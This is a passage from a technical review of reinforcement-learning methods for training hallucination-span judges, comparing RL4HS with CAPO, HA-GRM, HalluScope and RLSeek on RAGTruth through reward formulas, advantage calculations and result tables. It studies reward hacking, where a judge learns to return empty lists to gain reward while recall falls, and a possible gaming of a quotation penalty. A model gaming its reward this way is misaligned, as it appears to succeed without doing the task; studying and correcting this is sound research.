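Averaged over both responses, an empty list has an advantage of +0.23 and a list of spans has an advantage of −0.23. Training on these outputs would make empty lists more common in general.

Su and colleagues measured this in the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. In all three RAGTruth tasks, empty lists received higher advantages on average than lists with spans. When they trained the model, its precision stayed high but its recall gradually fell. A surplus of faithful responses can't explain the fall, because they had weighted the training data so that faithful and unfaithful responses counted equally. They call the behaviour reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without getting better at the task.

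### Shrinking the reward

Su and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, giving less than one point for a correct empty list, has no effect in GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction.

To see why, take a faithful response with eight outputs, six of which are correctly empty. Let c be the reward for a correct empty list. The other two outputs earn 0. Then

mean = 6c / 8 = 0.75c

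standard deviation = √(0.75 × 0.25) × c = 0.433c

advantage of an empty list = (c − 0.75c) / 0.433c = +0.58

advantage of a list with spans = (0 − 0.75c) / 0.433c = −1.73

The c cancels, so the advantages are the same whether the reward is 1, 0.5 or 0.1. This happens because every incorrect output on a faithful response earns zero. Changing c therefore rescales all the rewards in the group together. (The tiny constant δ in the denominator would matter only if c were almost as small.)

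The advantages depend on the share p of outputs that are correct. A correct output has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and an incorrect one has −√(p/(1 − p)). With 15 correct outputs out of 16, the single false alarm has an advantage of −3.87.

Liu and colleagues call GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard inputs a difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that the weight on a small improvement is lowest when half the outputs are correct and grows without limit as the share of correct outputs approaches 0% or 100%. So a judge that already marks nothing in most faithful responses still gets a strong signal against its few remaining false alarms.

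### Class-Aware Policy Optimization

Su and colleagues instead make their correction after the division, where it can't cancel. Their method, Class-Aware Policy Optimization or CAPO, multiplies the advantage of every output on a faithful response by a constant α:

new advantage = α × old advantage

Advantages on unfaithful responses stay the same. The researchers set α to 0.5 based on validation results. In the example with six correct outputs, the advantages of +0.58 and −1.73 become +0.29 and −0.87. In the earlier example with two responses, the average advantage of an empty list falls from +0.23 to −0.02, so the incentive to return one practically disappears.

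Dong and colleagues call this kind of scaling mathematically unsound. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, and they argue that scaling them afterwards can shift that average and distort the updates. But CAPO uses the same α for every output on a given response, so the scaled advantages still average zero. The objection applies to a factor that varies within a group. Dong and colleagues' training became unstable when they took the advantages after the division and scaled them by a factor that depended on the length of each exchange.

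In effect, CAPO gives faithful examples half as much weight as unfaithful ones. Training on half as many faithful examples might work about as well, but Su and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Results on RAGTruth

The table shows span-F1 for each task, followed by the averages over the three tasks. o3 and GPT-5 were prompted to reason but were not trained on RAGTruth.

| Model | Summarisation | Question answering | Data-to-text | Average F1 | Precision | Recall |
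|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 36.5 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 42.2 | 30.0 | 71.2 |
| o3, prompted | 48.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 51.2 | 43.2 | 63.0 |
| 7B, SFT | 44.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 51.2 | 55.0 | 56.3 | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| 7B, RL4HS (with CAPO) | 50.9 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| 14B, SFT | 52.7 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| 14B, RL4HS (with CAPO) | 57.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 56.1 |

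At 7B, GRPO with the span-F1 reward improves on supervised fine-tuning by 4.1 points, and CAPO adds another 1.7. The gain from GRPO is almost entirely in precision, as expected given the bias towards empty lists. CAPO then raises recall by 3.9 points and lowers precision by 2.0.

CAPO helps more on some tasks than on others. On summarisation, F1 falls from 51.2 to 50.9 because the gain in recall is too small to make up for the loss of precision. On question answering, F1 rises by 1.4 points, but the standard deviation that Su and colleagues report for RL4HS on that task is 4.4. Only the 4.1-point gain on data-to-text is clearly larger than the variation between runs, which is 0.5 or less there. Data-to-text is also the only task in which most responses are unfaithful, so an excessive preference for empty lists probably does the most harm there.

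The prompted models make the opposite mistake. GPT-5 finds 71 percent of the unfaithful characters, but 70 percent of the characters it marks are ones the annotators didn't mark. Part of this gap may come from RAGTruth's conventions, such as counting it as unfaithful when an article treats an empty field as "no". The prompted models are only asked whether the text contains hallucinations, with no definition of the term, while the trained judges learned the conventions from thousands of examples. The two OpenAI models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

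Su and colleagues conclude that learned reasoning is highly beneficial because RL4HS outperforms supervised fine-tuning. However, their fine-tuned model lists spans without reasoning, so RL4HS differs from it in both the reasoning and the training method. Separating their effects would require a model trained with the same reward but no reasoning, and they don't report one.

### An independent rerun

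Dong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a newer reasoning model. They first fine-tuned it on 5,090 RAGTruth examples with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping the attempts with the highest span-F1. They then trained it further on another 10,000 examples with either GRPO or CAPO.

| Model | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT | 58.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 84.7 |
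| 4B, GRPO | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 84.0 |
| 4B, CAPO | 60.4 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 83.9 |

The bias appears here too, with GRPO raising precision by 8.9 points and lowering recall by 4.8. CAPO recovers most of the lost recall but loses some precision. The overall score hardly changes, averaging 59.75 for CAPO and 59.49 for GRPO over ten test runs of each model. These runs repeated only the testing, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the models were trained again.

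All three versions reason before they answer, so the 1.5-point gain from GRPO can't come from adding reasoning. It could still come partly from the 10,000 extra examples, which the fine-tuned model wasn't trained on.

In both teams' experiments, the judge got better at locating errors after training with the span reward, but no better at deciding whether a response contained any. Su and colleagues' 7B model had a response-level F1 of 77.1 both after supervised fine-tuning and after RL4HS, and their 14B model went from 77.9 to 78.0.

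The two papers combine the tasks differently, so their span scores are not directly comparable. Su and colleagues average the F1 scores of the tasks, giving each task equal weight. Dong and colleagues pool the characters from all three tasks and calculate one F1, so a task with more marked text counts for more. They estimate that RL4HS would score 56.9 at 7B and 58.3 at 14B with pooled scoring. They also note that Su and colleagues tested on 875 question-answering responses instead of the standard 900. That leaves 2,675 test responses in total, the same number that Huang and colleagues kept after dropping those marked as poor quality.

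### Testing smaller rewards

A smaller reward does have an effect in Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Su and colleagues used it to train the 7B model with three values of γ, the reward for a correct empty list.

| Training method | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, γ = 1 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| Dr. GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
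| Dr. GRPO, γ = 0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| CAPO | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |

Su and colleagues write that a higher γ increases recall at the expense of precision, but their numbers show the reverse. The reverse is also what the earlier calculation predicts. With a reward of γ for a correct empty list, listing spans is better whenever

q > γ / (γ + f)

For a judge with an expected span-F1 of 0.5, the threshold is 0.67 when γ is 1, 0.5 when γ is 0.5 and 0.17 when γ is 0.1. A judge trained with γ at 0.1 should therefore flag even fairly unlikely errors, which raises recall and lowers precision.

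They also conclude that rescaling the reward can't solve the problem. The version with γ at 0.5 scores 54.7, half a point above standard GRPO, so they are wrong that all three versions do worse than GRPO. This version is also closer to CAPO than it first appears, because without the division, halving the reward on a faithful response halves every advantage in its group, which is exactly what CAPO does with the division in place. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raised F1 by 1.6 points and recall by 3.6, and lowered precision by 1.9. Going from GRPO to CAPO had similar effects, raising F1 by 1.7 and recall by 3.9 and lowering precision by 2.0.

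The correction seems to work about equally well with or without the division. The division adds roughly another point in either case, though a difference that small could be noise. It also doesn't seem to cause the bias, since recall is even lower without it (45.8 against 47.3). The bias comes from the reward, and the division only prevents the simplest correction.

### New tasks and less data

Su and colleagues tested whether a judge trained on RAGTruth learns a general method for checking a text against its source or only the typical errors in each task. They trained 7B judges on two of the three tasks and tested them on the third, reporting the results in a chart without exact figures. On each unseen task, the judge beat GPT-4o-mini and larger open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, which often scored below 40, and was competitive with GPT-5. It came fairly close to the judge trained on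 all three tasks.

This shows that some of the skill learned on, for example, summaries and answers carries over to restaurant articles. But the unseen task had the same annotators and marking rules, and its responses came from the same six models, so a judge could do well by learning what these annotators tend to mark. The test also doesn't include a model fine-tuned on two tasks, so it doesn't show that learned reasoning transfers better than supervised fine-tuning.

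The span-F1 reward also worked on PsiloQA, another question-answering dataset with marked spans. After training on it, RL4HS scored 75.5 and the fine-tuned model scored 73.0.

RL4HS also kept its advantage over supervised fine-tuning when Su and colleagues trained both kinds of model on only a third of RAGTruth. Averaged over the three tasks, the 7B model scored 47.8 after fine-tuning and 53.5 with RL4HS, and the 14B model scored 53.1 and 57.2. (These averages are calculated from the reported task scores and differ slightly from the paper's overall figures.) At both sizes, RL4HS with a third of the data did better than supervised fine-tuning with all of it, which is useful because marked spans are expensive. GRPO gets 16 scored attempts from each marked response, while fine-tuning has one fixed answer to copy.

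### The learned reasoning

Su and colleagues also looked at what the trained judge writes before its list. They say that in the restaurant case it picks out a claim, checks it against the record and marks it if the two disagree. Two question-answering examples fit this description reasonably well. In one, the judge goes through a comparison of red and white blood cells and finds that none of the passages mentions their shapes. In the other, it flags advice to fertilise cool-season grass in the fall, because the passage covers only warm-season grass.

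A fourth example shows what Su and colleagues call a common mistake. The record for a comedy club gives its Friday hours as "18:0-23:0", and the article correctly says 6:00 PM to 11:00 PM. The judge converted 23:0 to 9 PM and so listed the Friday hours as unfaithful. In the same step, it read Saturday's closing time, also 23:0, as around eleven and accepted it.

Here a mistake in the judge's written reasoning matches a mistake in its list, as one would expect if the judge used its reasoning to choose the spans. This is only one case, and the judge could also have chosen the Friday hours first and then written an argument to fit. A better test would be to correct the conversion in the reasoning and see whether the Friday hours disappear from the list, but Su and colleagues report no such experiment.

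## Combining the verdict with an auxiliary span reward

A judge trained only on verdicts can earn its reward with lucky guesses. Training on span-F1 requires the judge to find the unfaithful words, but in the experiments above it did not improve verdicts beyond supervised fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues at Huawei tried to improve verdicts and span detection together. Their judge gives a verdict on the whole response and lists the unfaithful spans. A correct verdict earns an additional "auxiliary reward" if the listed spans overlap with those the annotators marked.

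The judge is HA-GRM (Hallucination-Aware Generative Reward Model). It is part of HARPO, a system that uses HA-GRM's judgements to train a text generator.

### Training data and reward

Yu and colleagues built HA-GRM on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO. For faithfulness, they trained on RAGTruth's summaries and answers and used its data-to-text articles only for testing.

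A judge used to train a writer also needs some ability to recognize good writing, so its training data includes examples from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The judge compares two responses to each prompt and picks the better one, considering helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity and completeness.

For a summary or an answer, the reward is

reward = 1 + span-F1 if the format is valid and the verdict is right

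reward = 1 if the format is valid but the verdict is wrong

reward = 0 if the format is invalid

For a writing comparison, the right choice earns 2, the wrong choice in a valid format earns 1, and an invalid format earns 0.

The faithfulness reward gives 1 point for any output in a valid format, even if the verdict is wrong. A right verdict adds only the span-F1 score.

### One unfaithful summary

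Suppose the judge makes four attempts at an unfaithful summary, all in a valid format. Three attempts call it unfaithful, with span-F1 scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The fourth calls it faithful. The rewards are 1.8, 1.4, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.332. The last column shows the advantages under a reward for the verdict alone.

| Judge's output | HA-GRM reward | Advantage | Advantage, verdict alone |
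|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, span-F1 of 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.51 | +0.58 |
| Right verdict, span-F1 of 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.30 | +0.58 |
| Right verdict, span-F1 of 0 | 1 | −0.90 | +0.58 |
| Wrong verdict | 1 | −0.90 | −1.73 |

When the reward depends only on the verdict, training reinforces all three correct verdicts equally, including the one from the output that marks the wrong words. HA-GRM's reward gives that output the same negative advantage as the attempt that detected nothing. This stops training from reinforcing lucky verdicts, but it also denies credit to a judge that has good grounds for its verdict and marks the wrong sentence.

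The format point matters only while the judge still makes formatting mistakes, because once every attempt has a valid format, they all get the point and it cancels. If three attempts give the wrong verdict in a valid format and a fourth has an invalid format, each of the three wrong verdicts gets an advantage of +0.58.

The value of span-F1 for two empty lists does not affect this example, because the annotators marked something in the summary, but it is crucial for faithful responses, and Yu and colleagues do not define it. If it is 1, the convention that Su and colleagues use, a correct verdict of "faithful" with an empty list earns 2 and a false alarm earns 1. If it were 0, both would earn 1, and faithful responses would train the judge only to keep to the format, not to avoid false alarms. HA-GRM raises far fewer false alarms on RAGTruth's answers than the untrained model does, so the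 calculations here assume a value of 1.

### Almost the same reward as span-F1

Under that convention, HA-GRM's reward is very close to the one Su and colleagues used. The table compares the two rewards when the format is valid and the verdict agrees with the list.

| Response | Judge's output | HA-GRM reward | Span-F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Faithful", no spans | 2 | 1 |
| Faithful | "Unfaithful", some spans | 1 | 0 |
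| Unfaithful | "Faithful", no spans | 1 | 0 |
| Unfaithful | "Unfaithful", some spans | 1 + span-F1 | span-F1 |

The two rewards always differ by 1, which cancels in GRPO, so the advantages are identical. The verdict matters only when it contradicts the list of spans. For example, a judge that lists the right spans and then calls the response faithful gets no reward for the spans.

HA-GRM therefore has the same bias towards empty lists, and the same flagging threshold of two thirds for a judge with an expected span-F1 of 0.5. Yu and colleagues do not report correcting for this bias, with CAPO or any other method.

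A reward with a real point for the verdict would behave differently. Take one point for the format, one for the verdict, and span-F1 on top. The four attempts at the summary would then earn 2.8, 2.4, 2 and 1, with advantages of +1.12, +0.52, −0.07 and −1.57. The right verdict with the wrong spans is now roughly neutral, and the wrong verdict is clearly the worst output. The threshold for flagging also falls, from 0.67 to 0.57. A correct empty list earns two points for verdict and spans together, and a correct flag earns 1 + f, where f is the expected span-F1, so flagging is better whenever

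q > 2 / (3 + f)

where q is again the probability that the response is unfaithful. Yu and colleagues don't test this version.

One argument for leaving out the separate point for the verdict comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studied GRPO with several rewards at once on tool use, mathematics and coding. When one reward was much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrated on the easy one, even if the developers gave the hard one more weight. The paper's remedy is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. A verdict is easier to get right than a span list, and HA-GRM's reward in effect applies this remedy, because a model that notices a response is unfaithful earns nothing unless some of the words it marks are right.

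The same paper describes a problem with adding rewards before GRPO normalises them. Suppose a group has two outputs, and each can earn two rewards of one point. If one output earns both points and the other earns neither, the advantages are the same as if the better output had earned only one point. The paper's method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then rescales them across the whole batch. GDPO could not separate the two outputs that earn 1 in the HA-GRM example, because they have the same reward before normalisation. It would help only if the verdict and the spans were separate rewards.

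### What the span reward changes

To isolate the effect of the span reward, Yu and colleagues also trained a version of HA-GRM with a binary reward for the verdict alone. This version still lists spans, but they don't affect its reward. Because HA-GRM's full reward is equivalent to span-F1, the experiment in effect directly compares a verdict reward with a span reward on the same base model. Su and colleagues did not make this comparison.

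The first table gives the response-level F1 on the RAGTruth test set.

| Version | Summarisation | Question answering | Data-to-text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 65.76 | 54.67 | 85.41 | 74.58 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.10 | 70.48 | 65.09 | 66.37 |
| GRPO, verdict reward | 69.02 | 66.47 | 83.71 | 77.40 |
| GRPO, full reward | 69.47 | 67.75 | 83.94 | 78.08 |

The second gives span-F1.

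| Version | Summarisation | Question answering | Data-to-text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 41.43 | 34.00 | 38.08 | 37.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.94 | 61.26 | 30.13 | 44.58 |
| GRPO, verdict reward | 48.53 | 48.74 | 39.31 | 44.43 |
| GRPO, full reward | 52.10 | 53.63 | 47.26 | 50.38 |

The span reward raises span-F1 by 5.95 points overall and improves it on every task, but response-level F1 rises by only 0.68 points. Verdict precision rises from 82.73 to 85.88, while recall falls from 72.72 to 71.58.

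These percentages are easier to interpret as counts. The next table shows how many unfaithful responses each judge found in each task, with its false alarms in brackets. Both figures come from combining the judge's precision and recall with Su and colleagues' count of unfaithful responses for that task.

| Version | Summaries (204 unfaithful) | Answers (160 unfaithful) | Articles (579 unfaithful) | Total (943 unfaithful) |
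|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 116 (31) | 111 (44) | 303 (49) | 530 (124) |
| GRPO, verdict reward | 127 (37) | 111 (63) | 447 (43) | 685 (143) |
| GRPO, full reward | 124 (29) | 104 (43) | 447 (39) | 675 (111) |

(The paper's data-to-text precision for the fine-tuned judge does not fit its F1, so that count of false alarms comes from the F1.)

With the span reward, the judge found 10 fewer unfaithful responses and raised 32 fewer false alarms, 20 of them on answers. It flagged 786 responses instead of 828. Raising the judge's threshold for flagging would also lower both counts, so the small gain in F1 may reflect more caution rather than better judgement.

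The gain is also small enough to be noise. Dong and colleagues measured how much such gaps depend on which responses are in the test set. Two of their 4B judges differed by 0.69 points in response-level F1, and the 95 percent interval for that difference ran from −1.0 to 2.4, excluding any variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues say they ran their generator experiments once, and they report no repeated runs or standard deviations for the judge.

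The improvement in span-F1 is more convincing. By the same method, Dong and colleagues gave a 3.59-point gap in span-F1 an interval of 1.5 to 5.8 points, so a gap of 5.95 is unlikely to come from the choice of test responses. The evidence is clearest on data-to-text, where the two GRPO versions found the same number of unfaithful articles and had almost the same number of false alarms, yet span-F1 rose by 8 points. Nearly all of that gain must come from marking the right words more exactly. On answers, where span-F1 rose by 4.9 points, the drop in false alarms also helped, because any words a judge marks in a faithful answer lower the judge's precision. RL4HS's scores also varied most between runs on that task.

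The drop in false alarms probably also explains why the verdict reward improved the spans without scoring them. The untrained model flagged 268 answers, of which 151 were faithful. Training on verdicts cut these false alarms to 63, and span-F1 on answers rose from 34.00 to 48.74. Span-F1 rose by barely a point on data-to-text, where most articles are unfaithful and false alarms matter less.

So the judge learns when to mark something mostly from the verdict reward, and what to mark from the span reward. Marked spans cost more than labels, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation of HA-GRM. Judging by this experiment, a developer who only needs verdicts would gain little from paying for marked spans.

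### The lead over supervised fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that HA-GRM, which is trained with reinforcement learning, has a response-level F1 of 78.08, compared with 66.37 for supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all of this difference comes from data-to-text, the task that neither judge saw in training.

HA-GRM found 145 more unfaithful responses than the fine-tuned judge: 144 more data-to-text articles, eight more summaries and seven fewer answers. If the fine-tuned judge had matched HA-GRM on the articles and kept its own results elsewhere, its overall F1 would have been 77.9, so data-to-text accounts for about 11.5 points of the 11.7-point gap in F1. On summaries and answers together, F1 is 68.2 for the fine-tuned judge, 67.8 with the verdict reward and 68.7 with the full reward.

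On question answering, supervised fine-tuning scores higher than HA-GRM on both response-level F1 (70.48 vs. 67.75) and span-F1 (61.26 vs. 53.63). It found more of the unfaithful answers with only one more false alarm.

The fine-tuned judge does unusually badly on the articles. The untrained Qwen3-4B found 86 percent of the unfaithful ones, but after fine-tuning on the other two tasks it found 52 percent. Its F1 of 65.09 is well below the 78.3 that a judge would get by flagging every article. Reinforcement learning hurt the verdicts on articles much less, lowering F1 from the untrained model's 85.41 to HA-GRM's 83.94.

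One likely cause is that unfaithful responses are less common in the training data than in the test data. About 31 percent of the summaries and answers in RAGTruth's training data are unfaithful, by Su and colleagues' counts, compared with 64 percent of the test articles. A judge that has learned to expect mostly faithful text will miss many errors in the articles. This would affect both training methods, but GRPO trains on outputs the model already produces, so it may change the model's behavior less. RAGTruth also has no worked reasoning to copy, so the fine-tuned judge may have learned to answer without checking the source step by step. Yu and colleagues do not describe the outputs it learned to reproduce.

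The gap closes when the articles are part of the training data. Dong and colleagues trained their 4B judge on all three tasks, and its response-level F1 on the articles was 91.7 both after supervised fine-tuning and after further training with GRPO. Between those two stages, F1 fell from 73.6 to 69.5 on summaries and from 73.0 to 71.7 on answers. Their fine-tuning examples included written reasoning, so the two experiments differ in more than the choice of tasks.

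Su and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning transfers to an unseen task better than supervised fine-tuning, and HA-GRM's results help answer this. Yu and colleagues trained judges both ways on summaries and answers, then tested them on articles. The untrained model's span-F1 on the articles was 38.08. Fine-tuning lowered it to 30.13, the verdict reward raised it slightly to 39.31, and the full reward raised it to 47.26. In this test, skill at marking the right words carried over to a new kind of text only when the judge learned it by reinforcement learning. The comparison covers one model and one unseen task, with the same annotators and marking rules throughout.

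If a developer has labeled examples of the task, fine-tuning is simpler, and it did better on question answering. If the judge must also check kinds of text missing from the training data, HA-GRM's reward looks safer, although any such comparison should include the untrained model.

### The cost of adding writing preferences

Yu and colleagues also trained a judge on faithfulness alone, to see whether the writing comparisons interfere. They measured preference judgements on Auto-J, a set of response pairs in which people chose the better one.

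| Training data | RAGTruth, response-level F1 | Auto-J, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.58 | 57.22 |
| Faithfulness | 78.41 | 57.31 |
| Faithfulness and writing | 78.08 | 59.91 |

Adding the writing data lowered F1 on RAGTruth by 0.33 points and raised accuracy on Auto-J by 2.6. The drop in F1 is about half the size of the gain from the span reward, and it could equally be noise. Learning to check faithfulness made almost no difference to the judge's preferences, so the two abilities seem fairly separate in a model of this size.

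The writing data also complicates the main comparison. The full version was trained on it, but Yu and colleagues say only that the version with the verdict reward used response-level binary rewards. If that version had no writing data, it should be compared with the judge trained on faithfulness alone. The span reward would then add 1.01 points of response-level F1 instead of 0.68, which could still be noise, judging by Dong and colleagues' interval.

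### Matching spans one to one

Span-F1 pools all the marked characters, so long spans count for more than short ones. Suppose a response contains a false sentence of 95 characters and a wrong date of 5 characters. A judge that marks only the sentence has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.95 and a span-F1 of 0.97. Missing the date lowers the score by only 0.03, although a reader might care more about the date than the sentence.

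*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang et al., 2026) uses a reward that counts every span equally. Its detectors, which have four and eight billion parameters, check a model's response about an image. They copy out the response with tags around the errors and assign each error one of twelve types, such as a wrong colour, misread text or a faulty calculation. This task is broader than checking faithfulness because it includes mistakes in arithmetic and general knowledge.

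The reward first pairs the detector's spans with the true ones. Each span can belong to only one pair, and an algorithm chooses the pairs with the greatest total overlap. The overlap of a pair is the number of tokens in both spans divided by the number in either. If there are m true spans and the detector marks n, then

detection = (sum of overlaps / m) × exp(−(n − m)² / m)

type = sum of overlaps for pairs with the right type / m

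reward = 0.7 × detection + 0.3 × type

The exponential factor is 1 when the detector marks the right number of spans, and it shrinks as the detector's count gets further from that number. An output with an invalid format scores 0.

Jin and colleagues' instructions to the detector include the sample sentence "The bright red sports car is parked near a lake." Its three errors are "bright red", "sports" and "parked near a lake". Suppose the detector marks "bright red" and "sports car", both with the right type. If each word counts as one token, the overlaps are 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, or 0.5 per true span. The factor for marking two spans instead of three is exp(−1/3), or 0.72, so the detection score is 0.36. The type score is 0.5 and the reward is 0.40. If the detector gave "sports car" the wrong type, the type score would fall to 0.33 and the reward to 0.35.

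In the date example, a judge that misses the date gets a detection score of 0.5 × exp(−1/2), or 0.30, compared with a span-F1 of 0.97. However, one-to-one matching has the unintended effect that the detector must learn how the labels divide up an error as well as where the error is. If the annotators mark one long passage and the detector marks the same words as two equal halves, span-F1 is 1, but only one half can be paired. Its overlap is 0.5 and the factor for the number of spans is exp(−1), so the detection score is 0.18.

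This reward includes no verdict. It also can't score a response without errors, because both formulas divide by the number of true spans. This case should not arise in the training data, because Jin and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro mark the errors in incorrect responses and insert errors into correct ones. Training therefore never rewards HalluScope for leaving a response unmarked, the opposite of HA-GRM's bias, but it also doesn't teach HalluScope to recognise a response that is entirely right.

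### Rewards for the type of error

The type reward also reduces the reward for lucky answers, because a detector that marks a passage for the wrong reason will often give the wrong error type. It doesn't strictly require marked spans. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) uses a type reward without span overlap to detect errors in text about satellite and aerial images. It rewards the detector for a valid format, the right verdict and the right error types, and penalizes repetitive output.

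To test the type reward, Jin and colleagues trained their larger model without it and measured detection on MHALO, a benchmark of 2,000 image-based responses. A score that gives partial credit for overlapping spans fell from 64.0 to 61.3, and a stricter score, which counts a span only if its overlap is at least 0.5, fell from 57.6 to 55.3. The partial-credit score dropped most on geometry problems, from 74.7 to 65.2, but rose slightly on one set of image descriptions. Jin and colleagues conclude that learning to classify errors helps the detector find them.

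The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the type reward also includes the overlap. A pair with the right type earns more for a closer match, and the type reward has no penalty for marking too many or too few spans. Removing the type reward therefore removes the types and also changes how training scores the spans. A test that kept the overlap and removed only the condition on the type would separate these two effects.

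The weight on the type reward doesn't have a steady effect either. With weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the partial-credit score on MHALO was 62.0, 64.0, 62.9 and 64.9. The 2.7-point drop from removing the type reward is only a little larger than the one- or two-point differences between adjacent weights. The detection reward has a much clearer effect on classification. When Jin and colleagues trained on the type reward alone, the F1 for error types on their own benchmark, averaged over the twelve types, fell from 51.7 to 38.2.

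## Making the judge quote evidence and learn from hints

The span-F1 reward scores only the final list, so it gives no guidance on how to check a response against its source. It also provides no learning signal on inputs where every attempt scores zero. Two methods from 2026 keep this reward and each address one weakness. RLSeek makes the judge quote the source while it reasons, and SOPO gives the judge hints when it fails.

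### Errors and missing quotations

RAGTruth's annotators could write down why they marked a span. Niu and colleagues print the note for the ultrasound answer, which quotes both the source ("the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks") and the response. Huang and colleagues examined whether judges trained with GRPO on span-F1 also quote the source, and whether quoting is associated with better results.

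Huang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to classify whether any step that checked a claim in the judge's reasoning used identifiable words from the source. Its labels matched the majority view of three human readers on 96 of 100 samples. In all three tasks, reasoning without any quotation was about 20 percentage points more common among outputs with a span-F1 of zero than among the rest, and the gap lasted throughout training.

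Huang and colleagues suggest that poor grounding in the source directly weakens the judge's ability to locate errors, but they show only a correlation. The type of error could explain it, because a wrong date has a matching passage to quote, while a baseless addition such as the catering claim has none and may also be harder to find. Locating errors could also improve grounding, since a judge that has noticed a conflict knows which passage to quote. Training a judge to quote is a better test of their claim, because the inputs stay the same.

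### The quotation penalty

RLSeek's prompt instructs the judge to begin each step by stating what it will check, then copy the shortest relevant passage from the source between quote tags and explain whether it supports the claim. If the source has no such evidence, the judge must identify what is missing. In the paper's illustration, the judge checks the catering claim by quoting the record's attributes and notes that catering isn't among them.

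A judge can ignore these instructions or paraphrase, so Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the span reward:

reward = span reward − penalty

penalty = 0.5 if any step has no quote or an empty one

penalty = average of (1 − longest match / length of quote) over all quotes otherwise

The span reward is the one Su and colleagues used, including the full point for a correct empty list. The longest match is the longest unbroken run of characters that a quote shares with the source.

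Suppose the judge checks the ultrasound answer in two steps. In the first, it copies a sentence exactly, so the unmatched share is 0. In the second, it writes "best pictures are from 24 to 30 weeks", which has 37 characters. The longest run shared with the source is 18 characters, "best pictures are" plus the space after it, so the unmatched share is 19/37, or 0.51. The penalty is the average of the two shares, about 0.26. If the judge's list has a span-F1 of 0.8, the reward is 0.54. For another output with a span-F1 of 0.6 but two exact quotes, the reward would be 0.6. If the first output had no quote in its second step, its reward would be 0.3.

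The penalty checks only that the words come from the source, so a judge could avoid it by copying one irrelevant word at every step. Huang and colleagues looked for this behavior and didn't find it. A language model rated about 96 percent of the quotes as relevant to the claim, with little change during training, and the quotes remained varied. But a relevant quote can't prove that something is absent. A judge that quotes one part of the restaurant's record could still have overlooked a customer review that mentions catering. This matters because baseless additions are the most common errors in RAGTruth.

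The penalty also gives GRPO a signal when every attempt at a response has a span-F1 of zero, because attempts with exact quotes then rank above the others. This teaches the judge to quote exactly, but not to locate the error. After GRPO's normalisation, even a tiny penalty can have a large effect. If four attempts all list the right spans and one incurs a penalty of 0.02, that attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed completely.

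### What the quotations add

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with the same GRPO settings as RL4HS but without Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), the correction that halves the advantages on faithful responses. The table shows results on RAGTruth, with span scores averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 54.4 | 64.9 | 47.3 | 79.9 |
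| 7B, CAPO | 56.1 | 62.9 | 51.2 | 80.7 |
| 7B, RLSeek without the penalty | 54.9 | 63.8 | 48.4 | 80.1 |
| 7B, RLSeek | 57.5 | 65.0 | 52.1 | 82.6 |
| 14B, GRPO | 56.6 | 66.3 | 49.7 | 83.0 |
| 14B, CAPO | 58.3 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 83.4 |
| 14B, RLSeek | 60.1 | 64.5 | 56.5 | 85.1 |

(The 7B span-F1 averages for GRPO and CAPO are 0.2 points higher than in Su and colleagues' paper, because the F1 scores for question answering differ slightly.)

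RLSeek beats CAPO by 1.4 points of span-F1 at 7B and 1.8 at 14B, which the paper reports as relative gains of 2.5 and 3.1 percent. RLSeek is ahead on every task at both sizes, but its lead is uneven. At 7B the lead is largest on summaries, at 2.6 points. At 14B it is 4.0 points on question answering and less than one point on the other two tasks. Question answering is also where RL4HS varied most between runs, and Huang and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

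The verdicts also improved, which the span reward alone had not achieved in earlier experiments. By the reported error rates, the 7B judge missed about 168 of the 943 unfaithful test responses, compared with 190 for CAPO, and raised about 158 false alarms, compared with CAPO's 168. Simply flagging more or fewer responses would have lowered one of these numbers and raised the other.

RLSeek does not change the reward for a correct empty list, so the judge still has an incentive to flag nothing. That incentive should be weaker for a judge that is better at finding the right words, because a higher expected span-F1 lowers the threshold for flagging. When Huang and colleagues added CAPO to RLSeek, recall rose by only 0.3 points, precision fell by 4.3 points and span-F1 dropped to 56.4.

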